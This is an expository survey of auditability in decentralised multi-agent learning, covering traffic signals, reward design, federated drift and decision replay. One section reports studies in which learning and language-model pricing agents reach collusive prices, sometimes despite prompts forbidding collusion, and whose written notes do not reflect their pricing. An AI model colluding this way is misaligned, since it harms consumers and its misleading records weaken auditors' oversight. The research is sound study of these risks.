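# Accountability and traceability in decentralised multi-agent learning

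## What decentralised learning is and what an audit needs

Decentralised multi-agent learning is a form of machine learning in which several programs share an environment, each improves its behaviour from its own feedback, and no single party sees all of the data. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) lists traffic control, electricity grids, cooperative robots, algorithmic trading and the sharing of resources between hospitals among the uses of systems with many such programs. Spreading out the decisions lets a system grow and keeps one failure from stopping everything, but it also spreads out the evidence, so after an accident the records of what each program did are incomplete and divided among many owners. The programs have usually changed by then too.

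### Traffic signals that learn

Traffic signals in a town can each learn to shorten their own queue. Each signal is then an *agent*, a program that observes, acts and changes its behaviour in response to feedback. *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Cameras or induction loops count the vehicles in each lane. At fixed intervals, the signal picks one of eight phases (sets of movements that cannot collide, such as straight on from north and south) and holds it for a set time. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. If the reward is the negative of the queue length, twelve stopped cars give −12. The signal's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a phase from its vehicle counts, and is usually a neural network. An *update* changes the network's parameters to make well-rewarded choices more likely.

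For the town as a whole, the goal is instead short journeys for everyone. Zhang and colleagues give the average delay of all vehicles in the network as the global goal, and explain that researchers use local substitutes such as queue length because average delay is hard to optimise from many separate places. A single controller for the whole town would not need a substitute, but it would have too many options to choose from. With eight phases at each of 196 junctions, the size of the largest network in their simulations, there are about $10^{177}$ joint choices.

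The local rewards vary. *Learning Decentralized Traffic Signal Controllers with Multi-Agent Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores a signal on the queues and waiting times in its own incoming lanes. *CoordLight* adds the queues in the outgoing lanes, which are the neighbours' incoming lanes, so each signal's reward also depends on traffic at the next junction. The town in the example uses the narrower reward, based only on incoming lanes.

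### The formal setting

Alqithami writes a system of this sort as a partially observed stochastic game:

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{S};\ \mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_N;\ \Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_N;\ T;\ \mathcal{R}_1, \dots, \mathcal{R}_N;\ \gamma)$$

"Game" means only that several decision-makers affect one another's results. There are $N$ agents. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the whole town, covering every vehicle and light, and $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Signal $i$ receives only a private observation $o_{i,t}$ from the set $\Omega_i$, which consists of its own lane counts. It then picks an action $a_{i,t}$ from $\mathcal{A}_i$, its eight phases. $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, so the traffic at one junction depends on what the other signals did. Each signal $i$ has its own reward function $\mathcal{R}_i$.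 The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

Alqithami splits the individual reward in two:

$$r_{i,t} = r_{i,t}^{\text{private}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{social}}$$

For the signals, the private part would be the junction's own queue and the social part would be the delay across the town. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 in the example. If all agents receive the same reward, the game becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which is the cooperative special case. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) concentrates on this case.

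The policy acts on the history of observations as well as the latest one, so explaining a single phase may require a long run of earlier counts. The policy also has a time index, because learning can change it at each step. Alqithami writes this update as $\pi_{i,t+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{Learn}(\pi_{i,t}, \mathcal{D}_{i,t})$, where $\pi_{i,t}$ is the policy of agent $i$ at step $t$ and $\mathcal{D}_{i,t}$ is the data that this agent has collected locally. The rule that chose a phase at 08:14 may therefore be gone by 09:00 unless somebody saved a copy.

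Independent Q-learning, which Amato presents as one of the simplest methods, shows what "Learn" can consist of. Each agent keeps estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. After every step it corrects one of them:

$$y = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b), \qquad Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha y$$

Here $h_i'$ is the history with the new action and observation added, $b$ is any action open to the agent at the next step, and $y$ is the value implied by the new evidence. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards $y$. Amato's formula uses a shared reward $r$, which in the town becomes the private reward $r_i$. Suppose the estimate for a north–south green is −20, the reward is −8, and the best estimate for the next step is −15. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $y$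 is −8 − 13.5 = −21.5, and the estimate moves to −20.15.

That small correction depends on what the neighbouring signals were doing at the time, but it doesn't record which signal did what. Amato notes more generally that an independent learner's estimates are averages over the other agents' actions and histories as they occurred during training, even though the learner observed none of them. So junction 8's behaviour partly explains junction 7's policy, but junction 7's own data doesn't record that behaviour.

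### What a central party can see

Systems that go by the name "decentralised" leave very different evidence behind, depending on what, if anything, passes through a centre.

*MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, defines *independent learners* as agents that each learn from their own observations and rewards without a training coordinator. According to Amato, this is the only choice when no central training phase is available. An investigator in the town would have to visit each junction and collect whatever its controller had stored.

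*Federated learning* uses a central server. Participants train on their own data locally and send their updates to the server, which combines them and sends back a common model. In the simplest version, if participant $i$ proposes the change $\Delta_i$ to the common parameters $\theta$, the server sets $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i$. An auditor could learn from such a server that junction 7 sent an unusually large change on Tuesday, but not what traffic prompted it. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, the auditor could not see junction 7's change either.

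In *peer-to-peer training*, participants send updates or rollouts directly to each other. Rollouts are recorded runs of a model on a task that others can then train on. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes a lighter variant, in which adjacent signals exchange only local observations and immediate rewards, with no town-wide or regional controller. One of its arguments against a regional controller is that an attack on it would bring the system down. Removing the controller avoids that risk, but it also removes the one place where a complete set of messages would have existed. A message from one junction to another may survive at only one end, at both ends in conflicting versions, or not at all.

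Decentralised learning differs from central training followed by decentralised action, which Amato describes as the most common approach in the field. *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, 2021) explains that developers using this approach train the agents in simulation or a laboratory, where the algorithm can use information from all of them. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. The training often relies on a central critic, a model that estimates the value of each agent's situation from joint information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the critic can use this information freely because the agents do not need the critic once they are running.

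A centrally trained traffic signal and an independently trained one look alike on the street. But with central training, one developer had access to every observation, action and reward, and if the developer kept them, a single request would produce the training record. Central training also depends on central infrastructure. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that this may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical, which are the settings where the case for decentralised training is strongest.

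Labels are a poor guide to whether learning is decentralised. Zhang and colleagues treat parameter sharing, where all agents update one common network, as an ordinary technique of independent learning, while Amato lists it as a form of central training. Amato's grouping is more useful for an audit, because a common network means that something combines the agents' contributions, and an investigator would want to look for records there.

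### Accountability, auditability and traceability

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the ability to determine whether conduct complied with a rule and who is responsible if it did not. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

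*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses "accountability" more broadly, for something that typically involves actors who justify their decisions and face consequences for them. The narrower definition fits a town of traffic signals better, because a signal controller cannot face consequences in any useful sense. Its operator or manufacturer can, and the narrower definition covers what one would have to establish before imposing consequences on either.

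*Traceability* is the ability to follow an outcome back through the decisions, messages and training that led to it. An auditable system needs a good deal of traceability, but that isn't enough if the records can be altered. For example, someone may trace a traffic jam to junction 7 using a file that the contractor edited the next morning.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from the form that a defensible verdict would take:

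$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the finding on whether it complied, $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the record. Each entry has its own condition. The paper covers agents built on large language models, which call tools and send messages. It examines how they behave at run time, not how they learn together. The conditions also apply to traffic signals if they are read somewhat loosely.

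Suppose the town has a rule that no approach may stay at red for more than 120 seconds while a vehicle waits there, unless an operator approves a longer red. One evening a side street at junction 7 stays at red for six minutes, with an ambulance in the queue.

The investigator first needs *recoverable actions*. Nian and colleagues measure coverage (the share of relevant actions that appear in the record) separately from fidelity (the share of necessary fields that remain for each recorded action). If the controller logged only the time of every phase change, but reconstructing a change also requires the phase, the lane counts and the policy version, the log has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.25. The investigator could not tell from this log which approach had the green light.

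*Coverage of the whole run* concerns what happened around the action, such as a camera failing at 17:40 and the signal falling back on a fixed timetable, or an operator taking over by hand. If the record omits such episodes, the investigator will blame the learned policy for behaviour that came from the timetable. A percentage can mislead, because a record that covers nine of ten phases of operation may lack one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also count the missing steps or time. They concede that their measure alone cannot distinguish an episode that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

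The framework also needs extending here. Nian and colleagues separate an agent's run-time activity, such as retries and approvals, from a model's life cycle, which includes training and deployment, and they address the run-time side. A signal that keeps learning on the street is doing both at once, so a record of the whole run has to include the update it made at 17:50 as well as the camera failure that evening.

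Another question is whether the rules are *checkable*. Nian and colleagues allow three results when someone applies a rule to a record: the rule was followed, the rule was violated, or the record cannot decide which. Let $F$ be the set of fields that the rule requires. If some field $f$ in $F$ is missing from the records of every step that could help decide the rule, the rule is undecidable. This follows because a decision needs all of $F$, pooling the records does not supply $f$, and further entries of the same design would also lack it.

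In the town, that field could be the operator's approval. If no log records approvals, ten years of phase changes, timed to the millisecond, will not settle whether the six-minute red was a violation. On a quiet night, when no red lasts longer than 120 seconds, an inquiry can find that the signal complied without the approval field. The formal statement ignores such easy cases by treating every listed field as indispensable, but the ambulance incident was not one of them. Nian and colleagues say this is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because whoever designs the log decides in advance which questions an inquiry can answer, and nobody can later recover a field that left no trace anywhere.

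Decentralisation makes such omissions more likely. Checking a rule about joint behaviour, such as one that forbids two neighbouring signals from both holding the ring road at red, requires synchronised clocks, but neither signal needs a common clock to shorten its own queue. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from fields, which excludes rules such as "Treat side streets fairly".

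*Attribution* means tracing the chain from the component that carried out the action back to whoever set it in motion. When an outcome has joint causes, the chain becomes a network of influences. Junction 7 may have held the side street at red because traffic had backed up from junction 8, which had just received a new policy from its manufacturer. Junction 7's log shows only the last link. Nian and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their trials, where the logging layer captured the immediate executor but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Separate logs are easier to join if they share an index. Amato describes a training method in which every agent stores its experience under a common episode number and time step, so that all of them can learn from the same moment. The method was meant to make learning steadier, but an investigator could use the same index to line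 up the junctions' records.

The last condition is *integrity of evidence*, for which Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only record rules out deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained record, each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. In a signed record, an outsider can verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them. If the contractor who maintains junction 7 can rewrite its database after the ambulance incident, the other four conditions are of little use, so the paper treats integrity as their foundation.

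Auditability in this sense depends on a set of rules and on thresholds that somebody has to choose, and the paper offers no empirical guidance on choosing them. The same town could be auditable for rules about red times but not for rules that involve two junctions. Nian and colleagues do not prove that the five conditions are enough, or demonstrate a complete audit of a deployed system. They tested separate mechanisms with tools they built themselves. They also leave open, among other problems, how several parties that each hold only part of the record could reach a joint verdict. This is one of several difficulties for language-model agents, but independent learners and peer-to-peer systems face it from the outset.

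## How agents that learn locally drift from the common objective

A group of agents can miss its common objective even if each agent learns exactly what its own feedback rewards. An agent's reward may leave out harm to others, or the other agents may change while it is still learning. Competing agents can settle into behaviour that harms the public, and participants in federated learning can make conflicting updates to a shared model because they train on different data. An auditor would find different evidence in a single agent's record in each case, and often the record would look normal.

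### A reward that leaves out the delay to others

Suppose ten route-planning programs, one per car, each choose between two roads every morning. Road A always takes 10.5 minutes. Road B takes $n$ minutes when $n$ cars use it. Each program's reward is the negative of its own car's travel time, while the common objective is to minimise the total travel time of all ten cars.

Road B never takes more than 10 minutes, so it beats road A whatever the other cars do. All ten programs learn to take it, for a total of 100 minutes. With $n$ cars on road B, the total is

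$$T(n) = n^2 + 10.5\,(10 - n)$$

which is lowest at $n = 5$, with 77.5 minutes. The programs lose 22.5 minutes every morning because a tenth car on road B adds a minute to each of the nine others, and its own reward doesn't include those nine minutes.

The *difference reward* of David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer puts them in:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the joint choice of all agents, $z_{-i}$ is $z$ without agent $i$, and $G$ is the common objective. In the example, $G$ is minus the total travel time. Removing one of $n$ cars from road B would save that car's $n$ minutes and one minute for each of the other $n-1$ cars, so its difference reward is $-(2n-1)$. On road A the difference reward is always −10.5. When all ten cars are on road B, each program receives −19 and would do better on road A. Programs keep switching until five cars remain on road B, each with a reward of −9. The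 best split is stable because a sixth car on road B would get −11, which is worse than −10.5.

This works in general because the second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action. If the other agents' actions stay fixed, any change in agent $i$'s action changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a reward with this kind of alignment "factored" and notes that every reward of the difference form is factored.

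A team reward, which gives $G$ to every agent, is also aligned, but in a large group the effect of one agent's action is hard to distinguish from the effects of everyone else's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compares the rewards in a simulation where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go out. A night is worth most with about six visitors and almost nothing when it is crowded, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement and scored 13.05 on average, while agents with the team reward scored 6.01 after the same 2,000 steps. Agents with a naive local reward, which split each night's value among those present, scored 3.25. An agent's share was larger on a quieter night, so the agents spread out evenly, about 24 a night, and overcrowded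 all seven. Their score also fell over time, so further learning took them further from the common objective.

These remedies require information that is hard to obtain. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that a team reward for routers in a data network would require sending every router the whole network's throughput at every step. The difference reward also needs a value for a situation that never occurred. The same paper obtains this value by setting the agent, and everything the agent affected, to zero while leaving the rest unchanged. This requires already knowing what the agent affected, which is much of what an auditor would be trying to find out.

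An agent can sometimes calculate its difference reward without information about the whole system. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* observes that in the problem of the seven nights, the nights an agent didn't attend cancel out, so the agent doesn't need central communication about all seven. Likewise, a program on road B could calculate its difference reward from its own travel time if it knew that $n$ cars take $n$ minutes. But real roads don't come with such a formula, so the program would need to know the other cars' delays.

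An auditor reading one car's log would find that it took road B every morning, in 10 minutes, when road A would have taken 10.5. The program chose correctly each time by its own reward, but the log doesn't record the combined nine minutes it added to the other cars' journeys. The most useful evidence is the reward function, which a designer or owner chose. If the program had trained on the difference reward, its log would show −19 beside a travel time of 10 minutes, and the extra nine would be the delay to others. These rewards are incentives and don't divide up the blame, since for ten cars they add up to −190, although the total travel time is only 100 minutes. An auditor would also need to know which reward was used each day, because some owners have a reason to switch it back. The best split leaves five cars on road A, with a journey half a minute longer than before.

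### A shared reward in an environment that keeps changing

Giving all agents the same reward removes the conflict of interest, but they still have to learn at the same time. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier illustrated the problem in 1998 with the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Agent A: $a_0$ | Agent A: $a_1$ | Agent A: $a_2$ |
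|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B: $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent B: $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent B: $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, for $a_0$ with $b_0$. Suppose both agents start by choosing at random and track the average reward for each action. Agent B's averages come to about −6.3 for $b_0$, −5.7 for $b_1$ and 1.7 for $b_2$. Agent A's are about −6.3 for $a_0$, −7.7 for $a_1$ and 3.7 for $a_2$. Both therefore move to their last action and earn 5. With A playing $a_2$, $b_1$ earns 6, so B switches to it. This makes $a_1$ the best action for A, and they reach 7. Neither agent can then improve alone, and if A switches to $a_0$ or B to $b_0$ while the other stays put, the result is −30. The value of $b_1$ to B rose from −5.7 to 6 and then to 7 because A's behaviour changed, while the rules of the game stayed the same.

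Relative overgeneralisation occurs when an agent underrates an action because it has mostly tried that action alongside unsuitable actions by its partners. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a game in which $n$ agents earn $n$ if all of them choose $a_0$, nothing if only some do, and $n/2$ if none does. If two agents play at random, $a_0$ and the alternatives have the same average reward. With three agents playing at random, $a_0$ averages 0.33 and each alternative 0.67. With ten, $a_0$ averages about 0.0005 and each alternative 0.13, so an agent is very unlikely to discover the value of $a_0$ by trial and error.

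Central training doesn't necessarily prevent this drift. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that training with a central critic that conditions on the agents' histories pushes the policies in the same direction, on average, as independent training. The separate policies cannot make effective use of the critic's joint information. *CURO* (2022) finds a similar problem in a larger task, where eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. A joint catch earns a reward of 10, and a lone attempt brings a penalty of 2. QMIX, which trains a central network to combine the agents' value estimates, never achieved a positive reward. It succeeded with a curriculum, which trains on easier tasks first.

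Shifting environments don't always prevent good results, though. Schroeder de Witt notes that independent Q-learning isn't guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration, but often performs surprisingly well in practice. The cases above are hard because failed coordination carries a heavy penalty, as it might for a pair of traffic signals if a new timing plan worked only when both adopted it.

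One remedy is a lenient learner, which ignores low rewards for a while on the assumption that its partner is still learning. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how this can fail when rewards also vary by chance. The learner may mistake a lucky result for a good action, but if it goes back to averaging rewards, it undervalues coordination again. The paper's method sets a range of credible rewards for each course of action, which filters out many of the low rewards caused by miscoordination.

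An auditor reading B's log has much the same difficulty as the lenient learner. The log doesn't record A's action, so the auditor can't tell whether a reward of −30 came from A's choice, a faulty sensor or bad luck. Action $b_0$ looks like a failed experiment that B sensibly gave up. If the two logs shared an index, an auditor could join them and see that every −30 came from a mismatch. Even the joined logs would include the reward of 11 only if both agents had happened to try their first action in the same step.

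### High prices that nobody asked for

In the climbing game, the designer can detect the failure from the agents' disappointing score. But competing agents can all score well while harming the public. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using Q-learning agents that set prices for two rival firms in a simulated market.

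Each agent's reward was its own firm's profit. Each agent used both firms' previous prices to choose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. It therefore had 3,375 values to learn, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The agents could not communicate and had no information about demand. At first they chose at random, and the share of random choices shrank over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and treated learning as complete once the price with the highest learned value in each situation had stayed the same for both agents for 100,000 periods.

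They expressed the outcome as a profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, and $\pi^M$ is what each firm would earn if a monopolist set both prices. $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive prices, where neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The gain is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, it lay between 70% and 90%. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses the same demand function at a larger scale, with a competitive profit of 22.30 and a monopoly profit of 33.75. At that scale, a gain of 85% would mean a profit of about 32.0.

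High prices can also result from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies behind them. In the setting they studied most closely, the average gain was 85%, and in about half of the sessions each agent was playing a best reply to the other. If one agent cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This punishment made price cuts unprofitable, and the agents had learned it purely by trial and error. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which weakens the threat of later punishment, the gain fell to 16%.

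Economists disagree about whether this carries over to real markets. One obstacle is that learning is slow. At the midpoint of the settings, it took 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, but leave the time scale as an open issue. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) list the long training among the barriers to adoption, along with the risk that competitors exploit such agents.

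Researchers have also disputed what counts as collusion when algorithms are asynchronous, meaning that they update only the value of the action they have just taken. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had analysed such algorithms. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the results depend on how an algorithm explores, and that asynchronous algorithms learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random rather than mechanically.

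The type of market also makes a large difference. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried too little to judge, were close to the competitive price. Two copies of UCB stayed near the highest price allowed. The high prices reported in 2020 are therefore a real result for particular algorithms in a particular market, but we should not expect them from every pricing agent that learns.

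There is still little evidence from actual markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. The paper says that deployments of language models are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

Language models remove the need for a long training period. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 set the price for each of two firms over 300 periods. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and each agent adapted because its prompts included up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation with the competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompt wordings, each tested in 21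 runs. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated the profit goal, and prices were lower when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In a revision of August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related pattern, in which agents choosing quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

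Instructing agents not to collude may not keep prices down. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports experiments with a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With an ordinary profit prompt, the model's average price was 1.67, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. When the prompt also forbade collusion, the average price rose to 1.90 and profits fell. Similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure was probably due at least partly to the small model.

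Two copies of one model are also an unusually favourable case for collusion. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one agent was instructed to care only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to the competitor's past prices. Three patient agents reached 36%, but five reached only 3%. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues say that their results hold when the firms' agents differ. The two papers' findings are closer than they seem, since most of Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs still priced above the competitive level. However, experiments with identical agents probably overstate the size of the effect.

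How a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and asked for a new price every period. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even when their products were identical. Other agents received a summary of past results every 25 periods and returned a set of probabilities over possible prices. When these agents were paired, their prices moved close to the competitive level. In follow-up tests, hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history had the largest separate effects, while the form of the answer made little difference. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must examine these deployment choices as well as the prompt and the underlying model.

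An auditor with one firm's record would find an instruction to maximise profit, a series of prices and no message to the competitor. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and there would be none. Bichler and colleagues describe a clear example. One seller followed a fixed rule of raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step after no sale. From the third period, a language-model agent matched that seller's price exactly. Both sellers made sales when their prices tied, so the price rose each time, and by period 21 both were at the ceiling. The first seller's log would show that its rule had worked as written.

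The notes of a language-model agent provide slightly more evidence. Fish and colleagues found that 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their agents' plans were about price wars, and most of these were about avoiding one. When they inserted such a sentence into an agent's notes and reran the period, prices rose, so the text influenced behaviour. The notes are still weak evidence in an inquiry, because in the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 pricing changed greatly without a matching change in the written reasoning. A successful threat of punishment may also never appear in the log, because no agent cuts its price. To find the threat, an auditor would need to force a price cut on a saved copy of the agent.

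### Averaging models trained on different data

In federated learning the participants do cooperate, but the common model can still miss the common objective. Suppose that the model has a single parameter $x$, and that two participants have the losses

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad f_2(x) = 2(x-1)^2$$

The common objective is to minimise the sum of the two losses. The slope of that sum is $x + 4(x-1)$, which is zero at $x = 0.8$, where the sum is 0.40. But if each participant trains fully on its own data, the first sends 0 and the second sends 1. The server averages them to 0.5, where the sum is 0.625. Both participants have minimised their own losses, but the plain average gives them equal weight even though the second participant's loss rises four times as steeply.

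More communication rounds don't remove the error if the participants keep taking many local steps in each. With a step size of 0.1 and ten local steps per round, starting from $x = 0$, the server's model reaches 0.497, 0.585 and 0.601 after the first three rounds and settles at about 0.604. With a single local step per round it would settle at 0.8, because the average of two single steps is a step along the average slope. After the first local step, each participant moves toward its own minimum. This is *client drift*, and *A Novel Pearson Correlation-Based Merging Algorithm for Robust Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) describes its consequences as slow convergence or failure to reach the desired result. Taking single steps avoids the drift but requires a message to the server after each one, and sending fewer messages is a main reason for taking many local steps.

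*SCAFFOLD* (2019), by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects each local step instead. Participant $i$ keeps an estimate $c_i$ of the slope of its own loss, and the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates. Each local step then becomes

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \eta\,\bigl(g_i(y_i) - c_i + c\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is the participant's working copy of the model, $g_i$ is the slope of its loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting $c_i$ takes out the participant's own pull, and adding $c$ puts in the group's. At $x = 0.8$ the two slopes are 0.8 and −0.8, so their average is 0. For the first participant the correction gives 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0, and for the second it also gives 0, so both stay at the joint minimum. If the participants measure $c_i$ at the start of each round, the same ten-step schedule goes to 0.900, 0.788 and 0.802, and closes in on 0.8.

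The paper proves that the method converges however much the participants' data differ, and at least as fast as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a model in small steps to reduce the loss. It also proves that the method is relatively unaffected when only some participants take part in each round.

Researchers still use SCAFFOLD as a baseline. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) compares its method with SCAFFOLD and others in simulations with 30 participants, of whom 20 join each round and take ten local steps. "Distributionally robust" training is meant to protect against the worst mix of participants' data, which changes the common objective. In the example above, the larger of the two losses is lowest at $x = 2/3$, where both are about 0.22. At $x = 0.8$, the first participant's loss is 0.32. An auditor therefore has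 to know which common objective the group adopted before saying how far a model has drifted from it.

The first participant's own log would show its loss falling during every round of local training, as expected. The log would not show that the common model had settled at 0.604 or that the joint minimum was at 0.8, because finding that minimum requires both losses. With SCAFFOLD, the participant's file would also contain $c_i$ and $c$. At the joint minimum these are 0.8 and 0 for the first participant, and the gap between them measures how strongly its data pull away from the group. But such a gap could come from a hospital whose patients are much older than average or from one that has falsified its records.

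## Why a local decision is hard to reconstruct afterwards

An auditor who suspects that a group of agents has drifted from its objective still has to establish what happened in a particular case, usually by working out how the agents made individual decisions. The most direct way is to rerun each decision, but learning agents often overwrite the information needed to do this, and some of it is never logged.

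### What an exact replay needs

At 17:54, junction 7 kept its side street at red while an ambulance waited there. To *replay* that decision is to run the recorded moment again and see whether the same phase comes out. The phase depends on four inputs:

$$a_{i,t} = F(\pi_{i,t},\ h_{i,t},\ m_{i,t},\ u_{i,t})$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is the policy at that moment, $h_{i,t}$ is what the agent had observed so far, $m_{i,t}$ is the set of messages it had received, and $u_{i,t}$ is a random number. $F$ is the software that runs the policy, and the investigator needs the same version of it too.

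A replay needs the random number because many learning agents choose partly by chance, so that they keep trying alternatives. Suppose the policy gave the ring road a probability of 0.7 and the side street 0.3, and the controller drew 0.42. Any draw below 0.7 gives the ring road a green, so the side street stayed at red. Without the draw, a correct replay would give the side street a green three times in ten, so no one could conclude anything from a mismatch. Programs produce such draws from a *seed*, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence, so a log can store the seed and the number of draws used so far.

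Reconstructing a decision requires the exact observation that the policy received. If a camera failed and the software replaced the missing count with an average, footage of the street would not show what the policy received. Solozobov (2026) therefore asks, for ordinary machine learning, for the versions of both the model and the software that prepares its inputs, along with any processing before and after the model runs (*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*).

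A successful replay confirms how a decision was made, but not whether it was a good one. Solozobov notes that many existing logs contain enough information to replay a decision but not to evaluate it. For example, a fraud model might score a payment at 0.72, just under the threshold of 0.75 for human review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, rerunning the model will only produce 0.72 again. The investigator also needs to know whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold for that type of payment. At junction 7, the investigator would need to know whether the controller had any way to detect an ambulance.

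Changing a decision in the replay requires much more information. If the investigator gives the side street a green at 17:50, the released cars reach junction 8 a minute later, and junction 8 may respond with a different phase. Its neighbours may then respond too. The investigator would need the policies of all these junctions and a traffic simulator good enough to predict where the cars would go.

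### Policies that learning overwrites

A traffic signal with a fixed policy needs only one stored copy of that policy. Solozobov's requirements for ordinary machine learning assume numbered model versions. They exclude systems that learn while they operate, because the decision logic of those systems is harder to recover. If junction 7 updates its policy every ten seconds, the policy that kept the ambulance waiting at 17:54 was in use for only ten seconds.

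The obvious remedy is to keep copies. Suppose a city has 1,000 such agents, each with a policy of 10 MB. Saving every policy once an hour takes

$$1{,}000 \times 10\ \text{MB} \times 24 = 240{,}000\ \text{MB} = 240\ \text{GB}$$

a day, or about 88 TB a year. A city could afford this, but the last copy before the incident would date from 17:00, and the policy went through another 324 updates by 17:54. Saving every version would take 360 times as much space, or 86.4 TB a day.

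Storing the inputs to each update and repeating the updates later takes less storage. If the observation, action, reward and random draws for one update take 100 bytes, the 1,000 agents produce about 0.9 GB a day. The investigator can then load the copy from 17:00 and repeat the 324 updates in order. This works only if the arithmetic gives the same results each time. Processors and software libraries can round differently, and the differences can grow from one update to the next. The investigator can check for this by repeating the updates from 16:00, which should reproduce the stored copy from 17:00.

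Large language models take much more storage. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 20 GB, so hourly copies for 1,000 agents that each train their own version would take 480 TB a day. Federated learning needs less storage because all participants start each round from the same common model, so the server can keep one copy per round. With a 10 MB model and hourly rounds, this takes 240 MB a day. But if the participants act on their local versions between rounds, the server's archive doesn't contain the policies they used.

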